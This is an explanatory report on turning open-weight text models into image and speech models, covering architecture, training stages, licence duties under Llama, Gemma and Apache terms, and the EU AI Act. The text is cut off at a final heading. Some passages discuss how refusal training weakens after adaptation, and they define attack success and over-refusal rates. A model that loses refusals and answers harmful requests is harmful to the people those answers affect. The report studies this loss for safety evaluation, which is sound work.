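# Building multimodal systems on open-weight instruction-tuned language models: which license terms and alignment properties carry over

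## How a text model is made to see or hear

A multimodal language model accepts images or sound together with text and, in most designs, answers in text. Most developers start with an existing text model, attach a component that converts images or audio into numbers the model can process, and train the combination further. The original text model is called the backbone, and the finished system is a derived model. Many developers choose an open-weight backbone, which means its trained parameters are published and anyone who accepts the terms can download and alter them.

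The developer of such a backbone has usually trained it to follow instructions, give answers people like, and refuse requests for things like malware. The backbone also comes with a license. How much of this the derived model keeps depends heavily on which parameters the builder changes and what data they use, so this report covers construction first.

### The path of one image and one spoken request

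A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna 1.5. Everything after that lookup is arithmetic on the sequence of vectors, so to make the model accept an image or sound, a builder has to convert the input into vectors of the same length and insert them into the sequence. An encoder, usually pretrained on images or sound, first turns the input into vectors in its own format. A much smaller network, the projector (also called an "adapter" or "connector"), then maps those vectors into the language model's input space.

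In LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 vision-language model that researchers still use as a reference, software first scales a photograph to 336×336 pixels. The encoder, a version of the CLIP model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, then divides the image into a 24×24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels wide (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). It turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers, which the projector converts into a vector of 4,096. If the user also types a question of 12 tokens, the backbone receives 588 vectors of this size and starts predicting the answer token by token.

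The original LLaVA was simpler still. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used a single matrix as the projector:

$$H = W \cdot Z, \qquad Z = g(X)$$

Here $X$ is the image, $g$ the encoder, $Z$ the encoder's output, $W$ the trainable matrix and $H$ the vectors that enter the backbone. LLaVA-1.5 replaced $W$ with a two-layer network, and *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that this improved the model's multimodal results.

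Speech is handled the same way, with the added complication of time. *Voxtral* (2025) describes two audio language models from the French company Mistral AI. If someone asks Voxtral a five-second question, software first converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a grid recording the energy in 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. The encoder comes from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and accepts only 30-second windows. The software therefore pads the clip to 30 seconds, which gives a grid of 3,000 time steps by 128 bands. The encoder halves the number of steps, producing 1,500 vectors, or 50 per second, and the adapter merges every four vectors into one. The backbone receives 375 vectors, equal in length to 375 text tokens, for a question that would take perhaps fifteen tokens if typed.

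Mistral's team tried other rates before settling on 12.5 vectors per second. On one set of spoken questions, that rate scored 1.5 points higher than the original 50. They suspect this is because each audio vector then carries about as much information as a text token. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) instead reports 25 vectors per second from a Whisper-based encoder, followed by a two-layer projector.

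The projector is tiny. In Voxtral Mini, it has 25 million of the model's 4.7 billion parameters, about half a percent. In these designs, images and speech do not have to be turned into words before they reach the backbone. The projected vectors sit in the same space as word vectors but need not match any actual word, whereas the backbone's developer used sequences of actual words to train it to refuse. That mismatch may cause most of the trouble with refusals in derived models.

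### Training in stages

Builders normally begin by training the projector alone. Liu and colleagues used 595,000 captioned images and adjusted only $W$, leaving the encoder and the backbone unchanged, to make the backbone produce the caption when given an image. Audio builders use transcripts instead of captions. Mistral's team trained the model on a mix of two tasks, transcribing the audio it had just received and continuing with the text that would come next. They too trained only the adapter during the first pass over this data.

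The model may not learn much at this stage. Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* that 10 to 20% of the standard 558,000 captions gave most of the benefit. They also computed a projector with no captions at all, by matching the average, main directions and spread of the image vectors to those of the word vectors. After the usual joint training, this projector beat the conventionally trained one in three of seven pairings of encoder and backbone and averaged 98% of its score in the other four. It did worst on benchmarks that require reading text inside images. The caption-fraction experiment used a small backbone (1.4 billion parameters), and none of the 16 benchmarks tests safety. Still, if the first stage mainly moves vectors into a range the backbone can process, most changes in the model's behavior happen later.

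The next stage uses instruction data, which pairs requests about images or audio with good answers. Liu and colleagues used 158,000 such pairs to train LLaVA: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning exercises. GPT-4 wrote the answers from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images. This stage changes both LLaVA's projector and its backbone. None of the three categories is for refusals, so every request in the training data gets an answer.

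For Voxtral, Mistral's team converted existing text instruction data to speech with a synthesizer. A model trained only on synthetic voices handled real ones poorly, especially accented ones, and tended to transcribe spoken questions instead of answering them. The team added questions cut from recordings of real people, with answers written by a larger text model.

Some builders add a last stage of safety or preference tuning. Mistral's team had Voxtral produce two answers to the same conversation, then replaced the audio with its transcript so that a text-only reward model could pick the better one. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) experimented with adding a safety stage to LLaVA-style models, using examples of dangerous images and requests. Documentation that lists preference tuning is little evidence about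 refusals, however. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes applying it to the part of the model that generates speech, to make the speech more stable. The part that composes the answer was tuned only on instruction data.

### Frozen, LoRA or full retraining

During each of these stages the builder has to decide what happens to the backbone.

The most cautious choice is to freeze the language model backbone. Its parameters stay as downloaded, and training changes only the projector and sometimes the encoder. For a text-only request with the same prompt and settings, a frozen backbone performs the same computation as before, though the limits of this guarantee depend on the design. Lee and colleagues note that early vision-language models with frozen backbones retained their language skills but struggled on multimodal tasks, which is why later builders began to unfreeze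 the backbone.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the middle way. The builder leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds a trainable correction to it:

$$W' = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ is tall and narrow, and $A$ is short and wide. For a 4,096×4,096 matrix, a correction of rank 16 requires training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The builder can later remove the correction to recover the original matrix. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), a typical case, trained the projector and a LoRA correction on top of LLaVA-1.5 to compare pairs of images. Even a small correction can have a large effect on behavior, so the number of trained parameters doesn't indicate how safe the result is.

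Full retraining updates every parameter of the backbone. LLaVA's second stage did this.

One model can go through all of these. In *Audio Flamingo 3*, Goel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) trained NVIDIA's audio model in five stages. They froze the backbone for the first two, training the adapter and then the adapter with the encoder. In the third, they retrained everything on question answering. In the fourth, they used LoRA to extend the model to longer recordings and short written reasoning. In the fifth, they retrained everything again for the chat version. "Frozen" and "fine-tuned" therefore describe a training stage, and a table that gives one word per model leaves out some of the history.

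### What the backbone learned before anyone attached an encoder

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning fixes this by training the model further on example requests and answers, so that it learns to predict the answer's tokens. Liu and colleagues later applied the same procedure to pictures.

Preference tuning works from comparisons. People, or another model, look at two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a reward model to predict these choices and then adjusts the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and minimizes, over all the recorded comparisons,

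$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the winning answer, $y_l$ the losing one, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a fixed copy of it from before this stage. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the tie to the fixed copy. The loss falls when the model makes the winner more likely, relative to that copy, than the loser.

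Developers teach a model to refuse in the same way they teach it other behavior. They add harmful requests to the instruction data with a polite refusal as the model answer, and to the comparisons with the refusal as the winner. The resulting refusals are rather stereotyped. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, found that all 300 refusals they examined from Qwen2.5-Omni opened with "I'm", while none of 180 compliant answers began with "I".

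Backbones differ in how much of this training they have had. Of the two that Lee and colleagues used, LLaMA-2 Chat had been trained with RLHF, while Tulu-2 had been fine-tuned only on example answers.

The main reason to start from an instruction-tuned model rather than the raw pretrained one is that it can already hold a conversation. Liu and colleagues chose Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA, because they judged it the best at following instructions among the models then available. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), a survey, reports that instruction training of the projection layer alone was enough for LLaVA's chat demonstration, though it took longer. The ability to chat must therefore have come from Vicuna. Building on such a model also takes little compute. LLaVA-1.5 took about 6 hours for the first stage and 20 for the second on eight A100 processors, or roughly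 208 processor-hours in all.

### Some derived models and their backbones

LLaVA's template is still in use. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, presents it as the minimal form of a system centered on a language model. *Script* (2025) describes InternVL2.5's successor, another well-known open vision-language model, as keeping the chain of image encoder, small projector and language model, with preference optimization among its training steps. The table's most recent entry is from the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026).

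| Derived model | Accepts, besides text | Backbone | Backbone during adaptation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (2023) | images | Vicuna | frozen, then fully retrained | Liu and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | images | Vicuna 1.5, from Llama 2 | frozen, then fully retrained | Gröger and colleagues; *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (2025) | images, audio, video | Qwen2.5 | frozen, then fully retrained | *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* |
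| Audio Flamingo 3 (2025) | audio | Qwen2.5-7B | frozen, full, LoRA, full | Goel and colleagues |
| Voxtral Mini, Voxtral Small (2025) | audio | Ministral 3B, Mistral Small 3.1 24B | frozen for the first pass | *Voxtral* |
| Ultravox v0.4.1 | audio | Llama 3.1 | not described | Foo and Lee |
| DeSTA2.5 | audio, plus an automatic transcript | Llama 3.1 | frozen | Foo and Lee |
| Qwen3.5-Omni (2026) | images, audio, video | Qwen3.5 | frozen, then fully retrained | *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* |

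The backbone column doesn't always show which version of a language model was used. Developers commonly publish both a raw pretrained version ("base") and an instruction-tuned one ("instruct"), and the papers on Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral name only the model family. A base version has had little or no refusal training, so there might be little to inherit, and any refusals in the finished model would have to come from the builder's own data. The amount of multimodal training also matters. After the frozen stage, Alibaba's developers trained Qwen2.5-Omni on another 1.2 trillion tokens of image, video and audio data, a far larger undertaking than training LLaVA on 158,000 examples.

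Some recent developers describe their models as multimodal from the start. If a model is pretrained on text, images and sound together from the beginning, it has no text-only ancestor from which anything could carry over. The label does not always mean this, however. The Qwen Team calls Qwen3.5-Omni natively omnimodal, but its language model starts from the parameters of Qwen3.5 and stays frozen during the first stage of training. (Alibaba offers the model through an API, so outsiders cannot rebuild it.) In a later stage, the developers take requests that exist in both spoken and written form and train the model to answer the spoken version as it answers the written one. Their stated purpose was to improve the quality of spoken dialogue, but this step would also carry over refusals if the requests included some that the model refuses in writing.

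### Measuring refusal

Suppose a tester sends a backbone 100 harmful requests. The backbone answers 8 of them harmfully, refuses 85, and gives useless or irrelevant responses to the other 7. Its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, is 8%. A lower rate is safer. Its refusal rate is 85%.

The tester also sends 50 harmless requests that sound dangerous. Lee and colleagues give the example "How to kill the python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. The backbone refuses 15 of the 50, so its over-refusal rate is 30%.

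Now suppose a builder adapts the model to images and the tester repeats the exercise in text. The adapted model gives 20 harmful answers, 50 refusals and 30 muddled responses, and it refuses 5 of the harmless requests. Refusals have dropped by 35 points, but attack success has risen by only 12, because many of the lost refusals became muddled responses. Over-refusal has fallen from 30% to 10%. Reporting only one of these figures can make the adaptation look like a failure or a success. The muddled category matters most with speech and images, since a model that mishears a request for a bomb recipe counts as safe on attack success even though it refused nothing.

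Metric names vary between papers. Lee and colleagues use "refusal rate" for refusals of harmless requests (over-refusal), and Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, call the attack success rate the "jailbreak success rate". The two teams also use different classifier models to label answers as harmful. Lee and colleagues detect refusals by searching the answer for typical phrases, which can miss an unusually worded refusal or count an apology before a full answer as a refusal.

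### Five things that may or may not carry over

People who ask whether a derived model "inherits the alignment" of its backbone are usually asking several questions at once. These questions need separate answers because evidence that helps answer one often doesn't help answer another.

1. License duties. These attach to the use, copying and modification of the backbone's parameters, whatever the new model does with a harmful request.

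2. Refusal of text requests. A tester can send the same typed request to the backbone and to the derived model and compare, which makes this the easiest kind of inheritance to measure.

3. Refusal of image or audio requests. There is no "before" here, because the backbone couldn't accept such requests. Roh and colleagues argue that the audio models they studied do refuse harmful speech, and that this refusal comes entirely from text training, with no audio safety data to reinforce it. That may be right, but the public documents can't settle it: the Qwen Team, for instance, lists Qwen2.5-Omni's instruction data by type of input and doesn't mention refusals one way or the other.

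4. Over-refusal. A derived model can inherit its backbone's excess of caution or lose it, and a loss may come from the same change that makes the model answer harmful requests.

5. General helpfulness. This covers following instructions and giving answers that people prefer. A builder's own benchmarks normally test some part of it, so a decline here tends to get noticed before release, while a decline in refusals may not.

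## What the license texts require of a derived model

A derived model's license obligations depend mostly on its backbone. Llama 3.1 imposes around ten, including one about what to name the derived model, while Gemma 4 and most Qwen models require the builder to keep a license file and some notices. All the main licenses allow the builder to add an encoder, and none requires the finished model to refuse anything.

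### The Llama terms

Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants a free, worldwide right to use, copy, distribute and modify the model and to create derivative works from it. That grant clearly covers adding an audio encoder and retraining the result. The builder owns the modifications, but Meta keeps its rights in the original parameters, so the builder can't distribute the combination without Meta's terms.

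Most of the Llama license's conditions apply once the builder distributes the model or makes it available, for instance as an online service. The builder must then provide a copy of the agreement and prominently display "Built with Llama" on a related website, interface, blog post or about page, or in the documentation. Each copy of the parameters must include a text file called "Notice" with a fixed line crediting Meta. The security company CrowdStrike puts the "Built with Llama" statement, the credit line and the full agreement on its *Legal Notices* page. If someone uses Llama or its outputs to create, train, fine-tune or otherwise improve a model and then distributes that model, its name must begin with "Llama".

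Meta gives examples of what counts as "prominently" in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. A mention in the first few sentences of an about page is enough, but one on the last page of a four-page article is not. In the same FAQ, Meta also accepts a link to the agreement, although the license itself requires a copy.

The license incorporates an acceptable use policy, so a builder who breaks the policy breaks the license. Licensees may not use the model, or allow others to use it, for crime, weapons, malware, fraud or unlicensed medical practice, among other uses. Some of the prohibitions matter more for a model that takes audio input than for a text-only one. For example, Meta prohibits using the model to operate critical infrastructure, transportation technologies or heavy machinery, which would probably rule out a voice assistant that steers a vehicle but not one that only changes the radio station.

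The 3.1 policy does not require the builder to preserve the backbone's refusals. The closest entry forbids licensees to "fail to appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of their system. A builder who measures a drop in refusals after adaptation and does not disclose it would arguably break this rule. Because the rule covers only known dangers, it gives builders an unfortunate incentive not to test for such a drop.

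Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) adds a ban, absent from the 3.1 policy, on intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures. The ban would cover someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals. It would not cover refusals that weaken as a side effect of training on harmless images, because the builder didn't intend to remove them.

A licensee also needs a separate license, which Meta can refuse, if it and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the Llama version's release. For Llama 3.1, released on July 23, 2024, that month is June 2024, so a company that passed the threshold later is unaffected. The count covers users of all the company's products, including those that don't use Llama. A company that was over the threshold in June 2024 also needs the separate license to use a speech model that someone else built on Llama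 3.1, unless it receives the model as part of an integrated end-user product.

Meta can end the license if the licensee breaches any of its terms, and the licensee must then delete the model and stop using it. The license also ends for anyone who sues claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe their intellectual property.

### The badge and the name

The naming clause and Meta's FAQ don't quite match. The test in the license is whether the builder used "the Llama Materials or any outputs or results" to create or improve the new model. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 into a speech model clearly meets that test, so under the license text the model needs both the badge and the name.

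Meta describes two cases in the FAQ. A product that contains Llama needs the badge. A model trained with Llama's help, for example on synthetic data that Llama generated, needs the name but not the badge, because it may contain no part of Llama. Meta calls this second case "different from the case above", which a builder could take to mean that a model containing Llama needs only the badge.

This reading is risky because the synthetic data is only an example, and Meta repeats the words "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve" in the same paragraph. Following the license text restricts only a builder's choice of name. Still, the question affects Ultravox and DeSTA2.5, which both use Llama 3.1 as their backbone but don't have names beginning with "Llama".

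A builder can also publish only the projector, which contains none of Meta's parameters, and let users download the backbone from Meta. The Llama 3 license would still have required the badge, because the condition covered any product that "uses" the Llama materials. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* shows that Meta replaced "uses" with "contains" in version 3.1. A builder who publishes only the projector therefore probably doesn't have to display the badge or include a copy of the agreement, unless a court decides that the projector is itself a derivative work of Llama. The naming requirement still applies, because the builder used Llama to train the projector.

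Meta's Llama 3 license also banned using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model, but Meta dropped that ban in 3.1. Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License* (2023), a distributor must supply the agreement and the notice file but doesn't have to display a badge or use a particular name. LLaVA-1.5 falls under these older terms because its backbone, Vicuna 1.5, is derived from Llama 2. The Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 licenses keep the naming clause and notice requirement from 3.1.

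### The exclusion of EU developers

From Llama 3.2 on, Meta's use policies don't grant the license for "any multimodal models included in" the release to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. The restriction doesn't apply to end users of a product that incorporates such a model.

Meta announced this policy before any of the models came out. In a 2024 statement quoted in ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*, the company blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* records that when Llama 3.2 came out, the multimodal models' pages on Hugging Face, where most developers publish open-weight models, displayed a notice that Meta had disallowed access from the EU. For Llama 4, Meta cited uncertainty about the EU's AI Act, according to The Decoder's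 *Meta releases first multimodal Llama-4 models, leaves EU out in the cold*.

The rule depends on where the company is based. A US company can have its EU office work on the model, and Meta confirms that the company can sell the resulting product in the EU. A company based in the EU can't take part in the development, even as an affiliate of the US company.

The exclusion almost certainly doesn't apply to an EU company that adds its own encoder to a text-only Llama model. The Llama 3.1 policy has no such paragraph. The Llama 3.3 policy does, but it covers only multimodal models "included in" Llama 3.3. Meta defines each Llama release as the models and software it distributes on its own download page, and a vision model that someone else assembles later isn't one of them.

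Meta has confirmed part of this. In *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, on the Llama 3.3 70B model page, ptrdvn asked whether the paragraph covered a text-only model. A member of Meta's Llama team replied that the restriction applies only to multimodal models. The team member didn't mention encoders that other people add, so the conclusion still depends on the definition.

Meta made the 11-billion-parameter vision model in Llama 3.2 by attaching image components to the Llama 3.1 text model. Somewhat oddly, a French company may not build on that vision model, but it may build a similar one from the same text model.

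Llama 4 offers no such route, because all the Llama 4 models Meta released accept images. Deleting the image encoder wouldn't help, since an EU developer never received the right to modify the model. Models derived from Llama 4 have the same problem. If a US team fine-tunes Llama 4 and publishes the parameters, an EU developer who downloads them still has no license from Meta for the part that came from Llama. The exemption covers end users of a finished product, and someone who downloads parameters to train them further is hardly an end user.

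### Apache, MIT and the Gemma terms

Apache 2.0, which the Apache Software Foundation wrote for software in 2004, requires much less. A distributor must include the license, mark the files it has changed, keep existing copyright and attribution notices, and pass on the project's NOTICE file if there is one. The license grants patent rights, which end for anyone who files a patent suit over the work. It grants no rights to the developer's trademarks. The MIT license requires only that every copy include the copyright line and the license text.

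Some developers add a clause to the MIT license. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, did this when it released Kimi K2 in 2025. Under its clause, any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display "Kimi K2" in its interface. Unlike Meta's limit, the clause lets companies above the threshold keep the license, and it also applies to companies that pass the threshold later.

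Google's older Gemma terms, which cover Gemma 1 to 3, resemble Meta's. They incorporate a list of prohibited uses, and a distributor must include those restrictions in its own agreement with recipients. The terms also define derivatives to include models trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma, even if they contain no Gemma parameters.

Google dropped these terms for its newest models. On April 2, 2026, it announced that Gemma 4 would be the first in the series under Apache 2.0, so that developers could build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service" (Google, *Gemma 4*, 2026). The models already accept images, and three sizes also accept audio, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*.

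Meta followed in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its license as Apache 2.0. Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, called the new license "markedly different from Llama" (Saini, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, 2026). Anyone who adds speech to Muse Glimmer therefore doesn't have to display a Meta badge or follow a Meta naming rule, and the EU exclusion doesn't apply.

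Alibaba licenses most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and a few under MIT. This was still the case in January 2026, when Chae, Kim and colleagues collected the documentation of widely downloaded models for *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). But the 3-billion and 72-billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5 came with Alibaba's own licenses, so a builder has to check the exact model and not just the family.

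| License | Backbones | What a distributor must include | Credit or name | Use policy in the license | Limit by company size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama 2, Vicuna 1.5 | agreement, notice file | none | yes | 700 million users |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 | agreement, notice file | badge; name begins with "Llama" | yes | 700 million users |
| Llama 3.2, 3.3, 4 | Llama 3.2, 3.3, 4 | agreement, notice file | badge; name begins with "Llama" | yes, with the EU exclusion | 700 million users |
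| Gemma terms | Gemma 1 to 3 | agreement, notice file, marks on changed files, use restrictions | none | yes | none |
| Apache 2.0 | Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer, most Qwen models | license, existing notices, marks on changed files | none | no | none |
| MIT | a few Qwen models | copyright line, license text | none | no | none |
| Modified MIT | Kimi K2 | copyright line, license text | "Kimi K2" for large products | no | none; size triggers the credit |

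### A worked example

Suppose a small company in Rotterdam builds a speech model and publishes its parameters under the name Llama Parley 8B. The model uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as its backbone and the encoder from Whisper, which OpenAI released under the MIT license. For training, the company records 100,000 hours of spoken questions and has one of OpenAI's GPT models write the answers through the paid API.

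| Duty | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Give recipients the Llama 3.1 agreement | Llama 3.1 license, section 1.b.i |
| Display "Built with Llama" prominently | section 1.b.i |
| Begin the name with "Llama" and follow Meta's brand guidelines | sections 1.b.i and 5.a |
| Include the notice file | section 1.b.iii |
| Obey the law, including trade rules, and the use policy, and tell users about known dangers | section 1.b.iv and the use policy |
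| Get a separate license if the company had over 700 million users in June 2024 | section 2 |
| Cover Meta's losses if a third party makes a claim over the company's use or distribution | section 5.c |
| Delete the model if Meta ends the license | section 6 |
| Keep OpenAI's copyright line and the MIT text with the encoder | MIT license |
| Don't use the answers to develop a model that competes with OpenAI | OpenAI's terms of use |

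The table omits the EU exclusion because the Llama 3.1 license doesn't contain it. It includes the 700 million threshold for completeness and because the threshold could matter to whoever downloads the model.

The last duty is a problem because Llama Parley may well compete with OpenAI's own speech models. If it does, using the GPT answers would breach the company's agreement with OpenAI, which could close the account or sue. But the people who download Llama Parley never agreed to OpenAI's terms, and their only license from OpenAI is the one for the encoder.

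The company could avoid the problem by having another model write the answers. If it used a larger Llama 3.1 model, Meta's naming rule would apply to the outputs too, but the name of the company's model already begins with "Llama". An Apache-licensed model would add no duties. With Gemma 3, the company would have to determine whether it was training its model to perform like Gemma, because if so, Google's terms would apply to the whole resulting model.

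The company can choose its own license for the parts it made, such as the projector, but it can't release the combined parameters under Apache 2.0 without including Meta's terms. DeepSeek's distilled models, which it trained on top of other developers' models, are a similar case. Chae and colleagues note that these models come under both the MIT license and the terms of the original model.

If the company replaced Llama with Gemma 4, it would only have to include the Apache license, keep the notices and mark the changed files, instead of meeting the requirements in the first eight rows. It could call the model almost anything, but Apache 2.0 would not give it the right to use the Gemma trademark as a brand.

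### Can anyone enforce these terms?

The discussion so far assumes that the licenses are binding. This is less certain than their wording suggests, mainly because copyright may not protect model weights. An open-source license gives permission to do something that copyright law would otherwise forbid. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that someone who violates the conditions of such a license can be liable for copyright infringement, but a model developer can rely on this ruling only if it holds a copyright in the weights.

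Peter Henderson, a computer scientist and lawyer at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that copyright mostly doesn't protect model weights. US law protects works of human authorship, and an optimization algorithm sets the values of the parameters. They make the same argument about most model output. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights or the output, it isn't clear that there is anything to license. They also observed that people constantly violate these terms of use, yet no developer had gone to court for damages or an injunction. Chae and colleagues accept the authorship argument but add that there is no settled precedent.

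A developer could point to the creative choices people make in selecting the training data and designing the process. Those choices might support a claim to the dataset or the code, but it is harder to see how they make the developer the author of eight billion weights whose values no person chose.

A license can arguably bind users as a contract even if copyright doesn't protect the model. Meta's agreement takes effect when someone clicks "I Accept" or uses the model, and it grants rights under Meta's "intellectual property or other rights". *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) provides some precedent. In that case, a US appeals court enforced the license on a set of CD-ROMs against a buyer who resold the telephone listings on them, even though it assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings.

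Henderson and Lemley think this route is getting narrower. Federal copyright law overrides state contract claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and some courts have applied this rule broadly. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had broken its terms by copying lyrics from it. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was in substance a copyright claim.

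A contract also binds only those who agreed to it. The company in Rotterdam clicked through Meta's terms to get the model. Someone who downloads Llama Parley from a mirror site may never have clicked on anything, and Meta would have to argue that using the model counted as accepting the terms. Meta's position is therefore strongest against the first builder and weaker against everyone who gets the model afterward.

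Trademark law may be a more dependable way to enforce the naming requirement. Meta permits use of the name "Llama" only as far as the naming clause requires it. If Meta ends the license, a builder who keeps publishing under that name could face a trademark claim, whether or not anyone owns the parameters.

Henderson and Lemley would leave many of these terms unenforceable, because the terms can deter legitimate research and restrict competition. They want legislators to decide which uses of AI are forbidden. Chae and colleagues would instead replace standard open-source licenses with licenses written for open-weight models that include the use policy. This would give recipients better notice of the terms, but it would address only part of the objection, because it wouldn't create a copyright where none exists.

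Even a valid restriction has little effect if nobody notices violations. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, found that developers have tools to see which license a model has but hardly any to see what people do with it. Anyone can check compliance with the naming and notice requirements, however, by opening the model's page.

### Use policies next to open-source licenses

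Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the licenses nor the model cards (the documentation pages published with the models) mention it. Chae and colleagues doubt that such a policy binds anyone who downloads the parameters, and they are surely right. US courts are skeptical even of terms that a website links to. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), an appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms linked at the bottom of the bookseller's web pages, because he had no reason to notice that he was agreeing to them. A developer who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face and never sees a link to Alibaba's policy has an even stronger argument.

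Even with a link, it's unclear whether a use policy can coexist with Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues argue that the policy would have little effect. Apache 2.0 doesn't expressly forbid use restrictions, but section 2 grants broad rights without limiting the purpose, and section 4 sets the conditions for redistribution. They think this leaves no room for a separate list of banned uses. They also cite section 9 for the point that nobody has to accept the license. This looks like a mistake, though the rest of their argument doesn't depend on it. Section 9 of Apache 2.0 covers offering warranties, and the rule they describe is in section 9 of the GNU General Public License, version 3.

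On the model card for its newest model, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta gives the license as Apache 2.0. The paragraph on responsible use adds, "Our Usage Policy can be found here [link]", where the bracketed word may be an unfilled placeholder. Meta lists any use that Apache 2.0 prohibits as out of scope, but Apache 2.0 doesn't prohibit any particular use. Unlike the Llama licenses, this card doesn't make the policy a condition of the license, so a builder can reasonably treat the policy as advice, at least for a downloaded copy. A hosting company can set binding terms for its own service.

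Section 4 of Apache 2.0 lets people who modify a work attach additional or different terms to their modifications or to the derivative work as a whole. A company that adds speech to Gemma 4 could therefore publish the result with a list of forbidden uses, and anyone who objected could use Google's original instead. NVIDIA already combines terms this way, offering Muse Glimmer under its own model agreement and noting that Apache 2.0 governs the base model.

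### When EU law treats the builder as a model provider

Some duties apply whatever the license permits. The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other systems. These providers must write technical documentation, give information to the companies that use the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A builder who modifies someone else's model might become a provider too.

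Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification, so it would document its own training and data.

For the company in Rotterdam, the calculation is short. The usual estimate of training computation, in floating-point operations (FLOP), is

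$$C \approx 6 \cdot N \cdot D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

One third of this is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. If the company's projector produces 12.5 vectors per second, as Voxtral's does, 100,000 hours of speech come to 4.5 billion vectors. Suppose the written answers add 1.5 billion tokens. One pass over the data then takes

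$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (6 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

or about 0.1% of the threshold. The encoder adds a little, and a few more passes would multiply the figure, but the company is nowhere near becoming a provider under this test. To cross the line with a backbone of this size, it would need about 5 trillion tokens.

Few builders come close to the threshold in the example. Training an 8-billion-parameter backbone on the 1.2 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen2.5-Omni's multimodal training would take $5.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, roughly a quarter of that threshold.

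The result can change if the backbone's developer keeps its training computation secret. When a modifier doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes one third of $10^{23}$ FLOP, the level above which it generally regards a model that produces text or speech as general-purpose. That makes the threshold $3.3 \times 10^{22}$, and a builder with 1.2 trillion tokens would exceed it. (For the largest models, which the law classes as carrying systemic risk, the substitute is one third of $10^{25}$.)

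A builder who counts as a provider under the AI Act is exempt from some of the documentation duties if they release the model under a free and open-source license, though they still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data. The Commission doesn't count a license as free and open-source if it restricts use by companies above a certain number of users. Meta's license has such a restriction, set at 700 million users, so a model derived from Llama wouldn't qualify for the exemption, but one derived from an Apache-licensed backbone could.

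## What repositories and model cards show builders doing

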